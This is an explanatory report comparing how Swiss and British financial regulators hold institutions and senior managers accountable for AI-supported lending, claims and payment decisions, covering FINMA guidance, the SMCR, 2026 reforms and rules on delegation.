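# Senior managers' accountability for AI decisions under Swiss and British financial regulation

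## The regulators, their rules and the use of AI in finance

Financial firms in Switzerland and Britain use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, how much to pay on an insurance claim and which payments to stop. Regulators in both countries hold the firm and its leaders responsible for these decisions, whoever built or runs the system. Britain assigns this responsibility to named individuals through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), while Switzerland places it on the supervised institution, its board and its executives.

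The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) is the single supervisor for almost the whole Swiss financial market: banks and securities firms, insurers and insurance intermediaries, fund management companies, managers of collective assets, and infrastructures such as stock exchanges. In 2024 it had 695 staff for about 30,000 institutions and products, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's (EFK) *Audit of the use of artificial intelligence in supervision* (2025). With that many staff, FINMA cannot inspect every model in use, so effective supervision depends heavily on how well institutions control their own models.

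Britain divides financial supervision mainly between two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct and consumer protection across the whole sector, so banks and insurers answer to both regulators, and lawyers call them "dual-regulated". Financial advisers and fund managers usually answer to the FCA alone. A faulty lending model at a bank can concern both regulators, the PRA because bad loans weaken the bank and the FCA because the bank may have treated borrowers unfairly.

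An AI-supported decision is one that an AI system makes, recommends or materially shapes. A system makes the decision when, for example, a bank's software refuses a loan because a scoring model estimates the applicant's risk of default to be above the bank's limit, and no employee looks at the case. A system recommends a decision when it proposes an insurance payout based on photographs and repair bills, and a claims handler approves or changes it. Its role is less obvious when it shapes a decision to block a payment. A monitoring model scores each transfer for signs of fraud or money laundering, the bank holds those with high scores, and an analyst releases or reports them. The analyst sees only the held payments, and nobody looks at the rest. According to a legal overview of Swiss fintech rules on Mondaq, FINMA accepts AI in this kind of monitoring, provided that the institution can explain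 in each case why it did or did not flag a transaction.

### The Senior Managers and Certification Regime

Parliament created the SMCR because the authorities had punished hardly anyone at the top of the banks that failed in the 2008 crisis. HBOS, one of Britain's largest lenders, needed a rescue that year, and by 2013 the regulator had fined just one of its executives. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a cross-party inquiry, concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or by pointing to collective decisions. Parliament enacted the core of the Commission's remedy in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. The regime started with banks in March 2016, reached insurers in December 2018 and took in most other FCA-supervised firms a year later. Both excuses are also easy to make when an opaque model shared by several departments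 goes wrong, which is why a regime designed for bankers' conduct has become Britain's main instrument of accountability for AI.

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has three parts. One covers senior managers, the people a regulator has approved to hold a senior management function, which is a role the regulators define, such as chief executive or chief operations. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which areas of the business are theirs. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can sanction the senior manager under the duty of responsibility if they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

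Certification covers people below that level whose work could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm, rather than the regulators, must confirm at least once a year that each is fit and proper for the job, and issue a certificate. The FCA's list of certified roles includes people who approve or monitor trading algorithms, so the regime covered automated decisions well before the current wave of AI. In July 2025 the Treasury consulted on removing certification from statute and letting the regulators design it.

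The conduct rules set standards of personal behaviour for nearly all staff, except those in ancillary jobs such as catering or cleaning. They include acting with integrity, acting with due skill, care and diligence, and being open with the regulators. Senior managers have additional rules, including a duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for is effectively controlled. In April 2024 the FCA published an *AI Update* on how its existing rules apply to AI. The law firm DLA Piper's article *Financial Services in Focus* highlights a passage in which the FCA interprets the duty of control as covering the safe and responsible use of AI, even at small firms. This matters because the regime's requirements vary with firm size. Dual-regulated firms and the larger "enhanced" firms must fill a long list of defined roles, while "core" and "limited scope" firms have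 only a few, so a small lender may have no chief operations function to which it can assign responsibility for its technology.

### What force the documents have

Much of the official writing on AI in finance is not law, and arguments about what a firm "must" do often depend on the kind of document that sets the requirement.

In Switzerland, Acts of Parliament such as the Banking Act bind institutions directly. FINMA can add binding provisions only by ordinance, only where a statute gives it the power and, unless the statute provides otherwise, only on technical matters of minor importance. The Bundesrat, the Swiss government, set these limits in Article 5 of its *Verordnung zum Finanzmarktaufsichtsgesetz* (2019). FINMA also issues circulars, which explain how it applies existing law in its supervision but, under the same article, may not create new law. The Bundesrat has defended this division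 as giving FINMA enough room to act, but not too much.

FINMA's guidance ranks below its circulars. Article 7 of the statute that set up FINMA, the *Bundesgesetz vom 22. Juni 2007 über die Eidgenössische Finanzmarktaufsicht* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2007), gives it two instruments of regulation, the ordinance and the circular. FINMA must consult the public, normally for two months, before it issues either. It can publish guidance faster because no consultation is required, but it cannot use guidance to impose a duty.

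Guidance 08/2024, *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (FINMA, 2024), has this rank, and most discussion of AI in Swiss finance rests on it. It is seven pages long and mostly a report. Under each of seven headings, from governance to independent review, FINMA describes what it "observed" at institutions and then what it "assessed" there. On data quality, for instance, it observed that some institutions had defined no requirements or controls, and it assessed whether internal rules ensured that data were complete and correct. FINMA makes few outright demands, but in the introduction it "expects" institutions that use AI to consider how this affects their risk profile and to align their governance, risk management and controls accordingly. The reporting style also suited the moment, since most institutions were still at an early stage with AI and still building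 their controls, as FINMA (2024) explained when it released the document.

FINMA's Guidance 08/2024 is not binding, but banks adjust their controls in response to it, mainly because the duties behind it are binding. Swiss law requires a bank to organise itself properly and manage its risks, without specifying what that means for a credit model, and the guidance shows how FINMA interprets those general requirements. Its findings come from supervisory discussions and on-site reviews. A compliance officer who reads that FINMA "assessed whether" institutions had an inventory of their AI applications can expect the same question at the next visit, and an institution without one will need to show some other way of keeping track. FINMA also announced that it would refine its expectations as it gained experience, so an institution that waits for a binding text may have to catch up quickly. Goldblum's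 consultancy note *Regulatory update AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the guidance was still not binding but still shaped how supervisors judged an institution's readiness.

Advisers' summaries make the text sound even stricter. The overview on Mondaq correctly says that the Guidance creates no new duties, but it also tells boards that FINMA expects an individual, and not merely a committee, to be accountable for each material AI application. FINMA wrote only that it assessed whether institutions had defined responsibilities and accountabilities, and that they found it difficult to assign responsibilities clearly to employees with the right skills. Naming one person may well be the sensible way to meet that concern, but it is the adviser's solution. The difference matters in a comparison with Britain because individual accountability is what the British regime adds.

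British financial regulation is based on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which Parliament has amended many times, including to insert the SMCR. Under the Act, the FCA and the PRA make binding rules, and a firm that breaks one risks a fine or the loss of its permission to do business. In its Handbook, the FCA marks each rule with an R and each piece of guidance with a G. Departing from guidance is not in itself a breach, but if a firm follows guidance in the circumstances it was written for, the FCA will treat the firm as having complied with the rule it relates to.

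The PRA's counterpart is the supervisory statement, which sets out how it expects firms to meet its rules. A 2023 statement covers model risk at banks, which is the risk of loss or harm because a model is wrong, unstable, biased or misused. A supervisory statement is not a rule either, but a bank that takes a different approach should be ready to show its supervisors that it reaches the same result. The FCA's *AI Update* has less force than any of these. It matches the FCA's existing requirements to five AI principles that the government had published, and adds no requirements.

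### Existing rules, applied to a new technology

As of December 2026, neither Switzerland nor Britain has a financial statute specific to AI. Both apply their existing technology-neutral rules, under which a firm has the same duties whether a clerk or a model does the work.

FINMA prefers technology-neutral regulation and is also legally bound to it. Article 6 of the Bundesrat's ordinance requires it to keep its regulation neutral between technologies and to give reasons for any departure, so FINMA would have to justify applying a circular to AI alone, but not issuing one on risk management. It sums up its approach as "same business, same risks, same rules". According to Mondaq, a Federal Supreme Court ruling on when securities dealers need a licence confirms that the same trading-volume thresholds apply to people and to algorithms.

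On 12 February 2025 the Bundesrat kept to its existing course, rejecting a general Swiss AI act in favour of amending laws sector by sector where necessary. It also decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Switzerland signed the following month, and planned to open consultation on a draft implementing law by the end of 2026. That draft is mainly about public bodies and fundamental rights. The pressure on financial institutions has come from supervision instead. FINMA had no AI statute to rely on, but in early December 2026 it was urging institutions to strengthen governance, restrict system access and monitor what autonomous systems do, according to EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026).

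In spring 2024, Britain's two regulators told the government that the existing framework, with the SMCR at its centre, already covered AI. Parliament has since passed no AI statute for finance.

Other laws also apply to AI decisions. Under Article 21 of the Swiss data protection act, an institution that refuses someone a loan by purely automated means must inform them and, in principle, let them ask for a human review. The European Union's AI act classes systems that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Swiss firms that serve EU customers must take it into account.

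### How many firms use AI

The newest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the firms that replied, 86% were using AI. The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) notes that the regulators warned against comparing the figures directly because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed.

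The warning deserves some weight. Participation was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and firms with something to report about AI may be more likely to respond. In 2026 the regulators heard from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. The 75% adoption rate in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is based on 118 firms, according to Tech Monitor, which also reports a rate of 95% among insurers. With samples this small, a few more insurers among the respondents would raise the overall rate even if no more firms had adopted AI.

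A government survey from early 2025 found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* compares this with the regulators' 75%. Across the economy, larger firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to have adopted AI, and the 21% figure also covers property companies. The regulators' percentages probably describe large banks and insurers fairly well, but they are a poor guide to the thousands of small brokers and advisers whom the FCA also supervises.

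Financial firms mostly use AI to support human decisions rather than to make them. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire in 2026, 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and 80% used agents to support human decisions. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to use them within the next year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

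The Swiss figures are older than the British ones. FINMA surveyed around 400 licensed institutions of all the main types between late November 2024 and mid-January 2025. In April 2025 it reported that about half used AI and a further quarter intended to within three years (FINMA, 2025). The half using AI includes institutions whose first applications were still in development, so it is a looser measure than the British one. FINMA counted 187 institutions as using AI: 100 banks and securities firms, 75 insurers and insurance intermediaries, and 12 others. Respondents had on average about five applications in use and nine in development, and 91% of the AI users had generative tools such as chatbots.

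Nearly two years on, half is probably too low. In June 2026, finews.ch's *Digitalisierungs-Transformation lässt noch auf sich warten* (2026) reported on a study from the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, which found that AI was gaining importance at Swiss banks but that the great transformation had yet to arrive. FINMA now treats AI as long established in the financial sector. Its annual risk report, covered by Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) on 2 December 2026, took that view and warned that autonomous agents widen both the possible uses and the risks.

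## Who answers for an AI decision in each country

British regulators trace an AI-supported decision to a person through documents the firm must draw up in advance. FINMA has no equivalent documents. It holds the institution responsible and, if the case is serious enough, works out afterwards what individual board members and executives did wrong.

### From a business activity to a person in Britain

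A large British firm lists all its activities, from mortgage lending and claims handling to information technology, and gives a senior manager overall responsibility for each. Banks, larger insurers and enhanced firms must assign every activity this way. The responsible manager supervises the area, reports on it directly to the board and brings its problems to the board for decision. A head of data science who reports to the chief operations officer does not meet that description, however well they know the firm's models, but the chief operations officer does.

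The regulators also set "prescribed responsibilities" that the firm must divide among its senior managers, such as responsibility for its policies against financial crime. None of these responsibilities is about AI.

Everyone with overall responsibility for an area must hold a senior management function. Each function has a number, such as SMF1 for the chief executive and SMF24 for chief operations. People who run an area but fit none of the specific functions hold SMF18, "other overall responsibility". The firm applies for approval and attaches the person's statement of responsibilities. At a bank, the PRA decides on most top executive roles, with the FCA's consent, and the FCA decides on others, such as compliance.

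Larger firms also keep a responsibilities map, a single document that combines the statements with the firm's reporting lines and committees. A supervisor who wants to know who is responsible for a model that prices car insurance can use the map to find the person responsible for pricing, then check that person's statement to see what they took on. Senior managers remain accountable for work they delegate.

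Firms seldom list AI as a separate activity, because they use it inside other activities. Who is responsible depends on what went wrong, but in a large firm it is usually one or more of four people.

| Function | Area of responsibility | Example of an AI failure in that area |
|---|---|---|
| Chief operations (SMF24) | Internal operations and technology | A software update feeds the wrong income data to a lending model |
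| Chief risk (SMF4) | Risk controls across the firm | A model stays in use after its error rate has passed the firm's limit |
| Compliance oversight (SMF16) | Oversight of compliance with the FCA's rules | Routine checks miss a chatbot that misleads customers about fees |
| Head of a business line (SMF6 in a bank's largest divisions, often SMF18 elsewhere) | The business itself | A claims department sets its model to make offers that are too low |

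Many failures involve several of these areas. Suppose an insurer's claims model begins to undervalue water damage after an update. The chief operations officer is responsible for the update, the chief risk officer for the controls that missed the error, and the head of claims for the customers who were underpaid. The regulators can investigate all three. Where two people share a responsibility, the regulators normally treat each as fully responsible for it.

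The head of the business line is usually the first person to consider, because the rules are technology-neutral and buying software doesn't change who is responsible for a claim or a loan. The chief operations function is a more natural choice for tools that the whole firm uses, such as a general-purpose assistant, because no single business line controls them.

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 84% of responding firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI, but most named three or more accountable people or bodies. Some of those were committees, which the regulators cannot sanction under the SMCR. A firm's internal policies can also name several people as accountable for AI when no senior manager's statement of responsibilities mentions AI.

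### Smaller firms and firms outside the regime

In core firms, the middle tier of the FCA's regime, the senior managers are typically the chief executive, the other executive directors, the chair, and the people who oversee compliance and report suspected money laundering. These firms have no chief operations or chief risk function, no responsibilities map and no duty to assign every activity to someone. If a small mortgage broker uses AI to sort applications, the director whose statement of responsibilities covers that part of the business answers for it. If no statement covers it, the chief executive is most likely to answer for it. A limited scope firm, such as a car dealer that arranges loans as a sideline, may have only one senior manager.

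The responsible person is easier to find in a small firm but has fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. The same director may choose the software, run the business that uses it and oversee compliance.

Payment and e-money institutions have always been entirely outside the regime, because they are authorised under separate regulations instead of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. If a fraud model wrongly blocks a transfer, a senior manager at a bank can therefore be held accountable under the regime, but one at a payment company offering much the same service cannot. The FCA can still act against the payment company itself.

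Stock exchanges, clearing houses and securities depositories are outside the regime for a different reason. Parliament provided for their inclusion in 2023, but the government has not brought the provisions fully into force and has no plans to do so at this stage, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Opponents of inclusion told the Treasury that these businesses give individuals little scope or incentive to take the kind of risks bankers take. That argument addresses the recklessness that the 2008 crisis exposed, but it is less convincing for errors in automated systems, which can happen without anyone being reckless.

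Appointed representatives sell financial products under another firm's authorisation, and that firm currently answers for what they do. They may soon come under Britain's senior managers regime. The government consulted on this until April 2026.

### Why Britain has no senior manager for AI

In discussion paper DP5/22, published in October 2022, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked whether a new prescribed responsibility for AI would help. They noted that the chief operations function already covered technology and the chief risk function already covered risk controls. Firms would have assigned the new responsibility to an existing senior manager.

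Feedback statement FS2/23, the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), summarises the 54 replies. Most respondents thought firms' existing governance was sufficient for AI, or that firms were already adapting it, and most opposed the new responsibility. Several argued that a firm has too many uses of AI for one person to answer for, and that statements of responsibilities could already cover them. Many wanted responsibility to stay with "local owners", the people who run the business that uses the model. Others objected that a duty specific to AI would not be technology-neutral. Two thought the duty would probably go to the chief operations officer and could overburden that person.

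A minority of respondents supported the idea because it would give someone an incentive to oversee how the firm deploys AI. Two of them added that regulators would gain a single point of contact.

Industry bodies sent almost a quarter of the replies and banks another fifth, so many of those who called the current arrangements sufficient would have had to pay for new ones. The regulators also rarely said how many respondents they meant by "most" or "many". The replies are good evidence of what the industry wanted in 2023 but weaker evidence that its governance worked.

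A lending model, a trading algorithm and a customer chatbot may use the same technique, but they create quite different risks, and the person who runs lending is best placed to judge a refused loan. If a firm had a senior manager for AI, the head of lending could blame that colleague for a bad model, while the colleague could reply that they never controlled the lending. A dedicated duty would also require a definition of AI. Most respondents opposed a regulatory definition, partly because it would soon be out of date, but without one a firm could dispute whether the duty covered a particular scoring model.

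The case for a dedicated role is stronger when a risk belongs to no single department. Six business lines may depend on the same supplier's model, for example, while each considers its own exposure modest. Somebody has to keep the list of models, set common standards and tell the board how much of the firm would stop working if that supplier failed.

Some respondents proposed a central AI function or committee, while others preferred accountability in the business areas. The Bank of England noted that a firm might have both. A firm can do this without a new rule. But several respondents also asked the regulators to clarify where accountability for the outcome of an AI application sits within a firm, which is hard to reconcile with the majority view that existing structures were enough. Firms seem to have liked the freedom to allocate responsibility but were less sure that they had allocated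 it correctly.

The British regulators have kept to the existing senior management functions rather than create one for AI. Their feedback statement FS2/23 summarised the replies and made no proposals. They took the same position with the government in 2024, and in September 2025 the FCA repeated that it planned no extra rules for AI. Banks covered by the PRA's expectations on model risk must make a senior manager responsible for managing that risk, which is the closest Britain comes to a dedicated AI role.

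### What the 2026 reforms change

The government and both regulators want to halve the administrative burden of the SMCR while keeping individual accountability. The first changes came on 22 April 2026, in the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (PS26/6, 2026) and the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026). They keep the basic structure and create no function for AI, but a few of them affect who is responsible for AI and how easily an outsider can find out who that is.

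*Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (Katten, 2026) explains that, since 10 July 2026, the holder of an SMF18 function at a firm regulated only by the FCA has been able to take on any prescribed responsibility. A large asset manager can therefore create something close to a senior manager for AI on its own. It can give SMF18 to a chief AI officer who reports directly to the board, and can now add whichever prescribed responsibilities suit the job.

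On the same date the FCA raised some of the financial thresholds for "enhanced" status by 30%. A lender or fund manager that falls below the new thresholds can become a core firm, which does not need a responsibilities map, a chief operations function or a senior manager for every activity. These firms may still be fairly large, and some will use AI heavily. The change reduces their paperwork but leaves a less complete record of who runs each part of the business.

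Firms also have up to six months to notify the FCA of changes to statements and maps. A firm that moves its AI team from operations to risk in January may not report it until July. If a model fails in between, the FCA will need the firm's internal records to establish who was in charge at the time. Firms also used to have 12 weeks to obtain approval for someone covering a senior manager's role. According to Katten, they now have 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can carry on until the regulator decides.

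The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. HM Treasury set them out in April, after receiving 58 responses to its consultation. The government will remove the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the 2000 Act and let the regulators decide in their rulebooks what firms must record and when they must update it. Some respondents said the statutory requirements help stop firms from diluting responsibilities through inconsistent internal governance. Others complained of having to file updates for temporary cover and minor changes in reporting lines. Both can be right, since frequent updates are a burden but the statements soon become inaccurate without them.

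The government also intends to end the rule that every senior manager needs approval in advance. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes the result as a dual-track system. Regulators would still have to approve candidates for some functions, while for others the firm would assess the candidate and notify the regulators. Anyone appointed by notification would be subject to the same duties and sanctions as other senior managers. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that the change could let in "bad apples". For AI, competence may be the greater concern, because an approval interview is one of the few occasions when a regulator can ask a future chief operations officer what they know about the firm's models before they take charge of them.

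The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which is needed for the new rules, had not become law by early November (Salem and Borley, 2026, *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*), but the FCA and the PRA have already started work on them. On 22 October they opened consultations on proposals that would end formal certification for about 139,000 people and, the FCA estimates, save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*). The number of roles subject to enhanced checks would also fall significantly (Bank of England, 2026, *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime*). The Lloyd's Market Association wants the regulators to move faster (Recamara, 2026, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*).

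If certification ends, the conduct rules will still apply to the people who approve and monitor trading algorithms, but senior managers will need another way to check that these people are competent.

### The institution, its board and its executives in Switzerland

Swiss supervisory law places duties on the institution. The Banking Act requires a bank to organise itself properly, which includes having separate bodies to run and oversee the business unless the bank is very small and simple. If an AI system causes harm because nobody was controlling it, the bank has breached this duty, and FINMA questions the bank first.

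FINMA describes the division of responsibilities in its circular 2017/1 on corporate governance at banks. The board of directors sets the strategy and the risk policy and is responsible for an effective system of controls. At least a third of its members should be independent. The executive board runs the business within those limits and builds the processes that identify and contain risks. Risk control and compliance must be independent of the departments that earn revenue, and internal audit reports to the board or one of its committees. A similar circular applies to insurers.

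The circulars' division of duties between the board and the executives is easy to apply to today's AI, although neither circular was written with it in mind. The board decides how much risk the bank will accept from automated lending. The executives decide whether a particular model is good enough to use, and must notice when it no longer is. Company law separately makes directors and executives liable for damage they cause by neglecting their duties.

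<br>

FINMA's Guidance 08/2024 applies the same approach to individual AI applications. According to *FINMA's expectations in terms of governance and risk management*, a commentary on the Swiss banking law site cdbf.ch, the guidance calls for clear responsibilities for developing, implementing, supervising and using AI. These tasks often belong to different departments, so a bank that follows the guidance may list four people as responsible for one model. The list is for the bank's own use. FINMA can ask to see it, but has not approved anyone on it for that role, and no statute makes those people answerable to FINMA for their assigned area.

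A Swiss bank can get and keep its licence only if its board members and executives have a good reputation and offer what the Banking Act calls a guarantee of irreproachable business conduct. FINMA assesses their integrity and whether they have the knowledge and experience for the post, both when the bank applies for its licence and when its board or management changes. If FINMA later concludes that an executive no longer meets the standard, it can require the bank to remove them.

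This fit-and-proper requirement resembles British approval at appointment. After appointment, a British senior manager has a statutory duty tied to a defined area, whereas a Swiss executive must remain a suitable person to help run a bank. A single bad model will rarely show that an executive is unsuitable, but ignoring repeated warnings about it would be much more likely to do so.

### What FINMA can do to an individual

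FINMA's most severe measure against a person is an industry ban. If someone is responsible for a serious breach of supervisory law, FINMA can bar them for up to five years from management positions at all the institutions it supervises. It can also issue a formal ruling that they committed the breach, publish that ruling with their name, and confiscate any profit they made from the breach.

FINMA cannot fine anyone, including banks. Other authorities handle criminal penalties. The Federal Department of Finance prosecutes offences under financial market law, which include giving FINMA false information. An executive therefore risks prosecution for lying to FINMA about how a model works, but not for merely supervising it badly.

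To take measures against an individual, FINMA must also prove personal fault by establishing who knew of the problem, who could have stopped it and what they failed to do. This is difficult if a committee approved the model, three departments ran it and nobody recorded who was responsible for switching it off. Confiscation is also of little use, since executives seldom profit personally from wrongly refused loans.

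### The proposed Swiss senior managers regime

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, nearly failed in March 2023, and UBS took it over in a state-arranged rescue. The crisis turned a technical complaint about FINMA's powers into a political issue. FINMA had already decided at the beginning of 2022 to seek new powers, according to FINMA (2026). After the rescue it argued publicly for a senior managers regime and the power to impose fines, and in December 2024 a parliamentary inquiry also found a need for action. By June 2025 the Bundesrat's plans included such a regime for banks, according to the Federal Department of Finance.

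The draft law followed on 12 August 2026. It would apply to banks with 250 or more employees, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026). Each bank would have to document who is responsible for which decisions. If something went wrong, the bank or FINMA could then act against the person responsible, for instance through that person's pay. FINMA could also include smaller banks, particularly those with poor governance, according to CMS's *Switzerland's too big to fail regulatory package*.

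CMS describes the regime as modelled on the British one, but unlike the British one it covers banks and not insurers, so nothing would change for the executive in charge of an insurer's claims model. FINMA would gain the power to fine institutions, but the Bundesrat has not proposed fines for individuals. Being named in the document would not be enough to establish a manager's guilt. According to the law firm Schellenberg Wittmer, FINMA has said that responsibility would not be automatic and that it would still need evidence of a breach by the person concerned. British regulators similarly must show that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps.

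The other way to hold individuals accountable is through their pay. Systemically important banks would have to hold back part of their top managers' bonuses and be able to reclaim them. FINMA could also force a bank to cancel or recover a bonus. Recovering a bonus that has already been paid would remain difficult, according to Bilanz's *Nun will der Bund den Bankern an die Boni* (2026). Cutting a bonus before the bank pays it is much easier.

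Before the consultation began, the Swiss Bankers Association's *Mammoth project enters next phase* (2026) supported a senior managers regime in principle, as long as the measures were proportionate. On 19 November 2026, the day the consultation closed, the association rejected core elements of the wider package, as trend.at's *Schweizer Bankenverband lehnt Aufsichtsregeln ab* (2026) reports. The association argued that many of the measures had no clear connection with the causes of the Credit Suisse crisis, and that small and medium-sized banks should not have to meet requirements designed for global ones. The second objection could obviously be made to the threshold of 250 employees.

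The Swiss Federal Council intends to send Parliament a bill in 2027 that would require banks to keep a record of managers' responsibilities. CMS expects the law to take effect in early 2029 at the earliest, and until then no Swiss bank has to keep such a record. Britain, meanwhile, is taking the details of its own record out of statute.

### A wrongly refused mortgage in London and Zurich

A hypothetical bank uses its own model to decide on mortgage applications. After an update, the model treats people who have recently returned from parental leave as if they had no salary. For four months it refuses several hundred creditworthy applicants, most of them women, and no employee looks at the cases.

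In London, the applicants' claims are against the bank. They can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order the bank to pay compensation. They may also have a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, because the error mainly affects women. Senior managers don't have to pay the applicants anything under these routes.

The FCA would investigate whether the bank had broken its rules. A wrong refusal is not in itself a breach, since lenders may turn down business and even good models make mistakes. But a bank that released an update without testing it, and then failed to notice a jump in refusals for four months, would struggle to show that it had adequate systems and controls. The PRA would also have an interest because, although refusing good borrowers hardly threatens the bank's survival, the same weakness could lead it to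 approve loans to bad ones.

The FCA would then check the responsibilities map. The head of retail banking, who is responsible for mortgage lending, would have to explain why nobody in the business questioned the refusals. The chief operations officer would answer for the release of the update, and the chief risk officer for the controls on the model. The head of compliance might have to explain why monitoring of customer outcomes missed the pattern. Each could defend themselves separately, and the FCA might conclude that only one, or none, had failed to take reasonable steps.

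If a senior manager is found at fault, the regulators can impose an unlimited fine, publish a censure, restrict or withdraw the manager's approval and ban them from the industry. The bank may also cut their bonus. Even an investigation that ends without a penalty can hold up a career for years.

The applicants have weaker remedies in Zurich. They can ask for a human review under the data protection act, which may be the quickest way to get the mortgage. The Swiss Banking Ombudsman can mediate but cannot impose a decision. In private business, Swiss law on equal treatment of women and men mainly covers employment, so a discrimination claim over a loan would be much harder to bring than in London.

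The Swiss data protection act also exposes individuals to criminal liability. Someone who deliberately fails to tell applicants that a machine made the decision can be fined up to 250,000 francs by a cantonal authority. A faulty model does not lead to this fine if the bank told applicants that the decision was automated.

FINMA would examine whether the bank was properly organised, rather than settle the applicants' disputes. It would check whether the executives had set up tests and monitoring for the model, and whether the board had made sure that these controls existed. If they had not, FINMA could order the bank to fix its controls and could appoint an outside investigator at the bank's expense. The head of lending would face an industry ban only if the breach was serious and FINMA could attribute it to that person. After an ordinary software error, FINMA would most likely supervise the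 bank as it corrected the model and take no formal action against any individual.

Under the draft law, a Zurich bank with 250 employees would already have recorded who was responsible for mortgage lending decisions. FINMA could fine the bank for breaking supervisory law and would normally have to inform the public after the proceedings. FINMA would also know from this record which executive to question first, but would still have to prove that the executive had breached a duty.

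## What delegation transfers and what it leaves behind

Senior managers and executives delegate most of their work, and an AI system often comes last in a chain of delegation that includes several people. Whether the manager at the top is still "responsible" depends on whether the word means performing the task, having the authority to decide, having a duty to oversee the work, or being liable to sanction.

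Suppose the head of lending at a British bank delegates small-business loans to a team leader. The team leader now assesses the applications and can refuse one without asking anybody. The head of lending no longer does either, but must still check the team leader's work, and the regulators can sanction the head of lending for failing to do so. The team leader also has duties under the conduct rules, but these don't reduce the head of lending's duties.

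If the bank replaces the team leader with a scoring model, it still delegates the work and the decisions, but it cannot transfer any duties to the model, and no regulator can fine the model.

| Meaning of "responsibility" | Does it move to a human delegate? | Does it move to an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the task | Yes | Yes |
| Authority to decide | Yes, within the limits the manager sets | In practice yes, if the output takes effect without anyone's approval |
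| Duty to oversee | No, though the delegate may have a separate duty | No |
| Liability to sanction | No, though the delegate may be liable for their own conduct | No |

Official texts use the word "responsibility" for tasks, authority, the duty to oversee and the liability that comes with that duty. The British rule on delegation refers to "delegation of your responsibilities", but under the FCA's guidance on that rule, a senior manager cannot delegate responsibility. The two are consistent only if the word means tasks and authority in the rule, and the duty to oversee and its attached liability in the guidance.

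### FINMA's statement and its source

In its *Risk Monitor 2023*, published on 9 November 2023, FINMA states that the "responsibility for decisions cannot be delegated to AI or third parties." Each edition of this annual risk report examines one longer-term trend, and FINMA chose AI for 2023.

The sentence appears between demands that institutions define clear roles and that everyone involved have sufficient expertise in AI. FINMA was concerned that AI applications increasingly inform decisions or even carry them out autonomously, while their results are hard to follow. Errors can then go unnoticed and responsibilities can become blurred, particularly in complex processes that span a whole company with little in-house expertise.

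FINMA therefore accepted that a machine might make the decision, but objected to an institution treating that decision as somebody else's. The sentence doesn't specify who within the institution keeps the responsibility, so the most natural reading is that the institution as a whole does.

Guidance 08/2024 does not contain the sentence, although Mondaq's article *FINMA guidance on governance and risk management when using AI* includes it among the points that FINMA "makes clear". The law firm VISCHER (2024) had already listed it as one of FINMA's supervisory expectations in August 2024, four months before the guidance came out. In the guidance, FINMA expressed the same concern by pointing to "scattered responsibilities" for AI applications and to the difficulty of allocating responsibility when systems act autonomously.

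The statement probably still represents FINMA's view. In March 2024, FINMA's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an extract from its annual report, referred readers to the Risk Monitor for details of its expectations. The lawyers Ben Hattar, Menoud and Bacharach (2024), in *FINMA Issues Guidance on AI Use in Financial Institutions*, read the later guidance as continuing the earlier principles in more detail.

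A risk report cannot create duties, so FINMA's statement about AI is only as strong as the law behind it. Elsewhere in the same report, FINMA wrote about third parties that responsibility for proper business conduct cannot be delegated, and cited its circular on outsourcing. It cited no provision for AI. It seems to have extended a principle about other companies to machines, which is reasonable if the reasons for the principle apply to both.

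### The British rule on delegation

The British rule binds individuals directly. The third additional conduct rule for senior managers (SC3), in the FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules*, requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that they delegate only "to an appropriate person" and that they then oversee the delegate effectively.

The FCA's accompanying guidance, *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules*, explains both. A senior manager choosing a delegate needs reasonable grounds to believe that the delegate has the competence, knowledge, skill and time for the job. The FCA gives the example of a compliance department with only enough resources for day-to-day issues. A senior manager who hands it a complex problem without checking its capacity acts unreasonably, however able its staff are. The same would apply to a bank that asks two specialists to check forty models.

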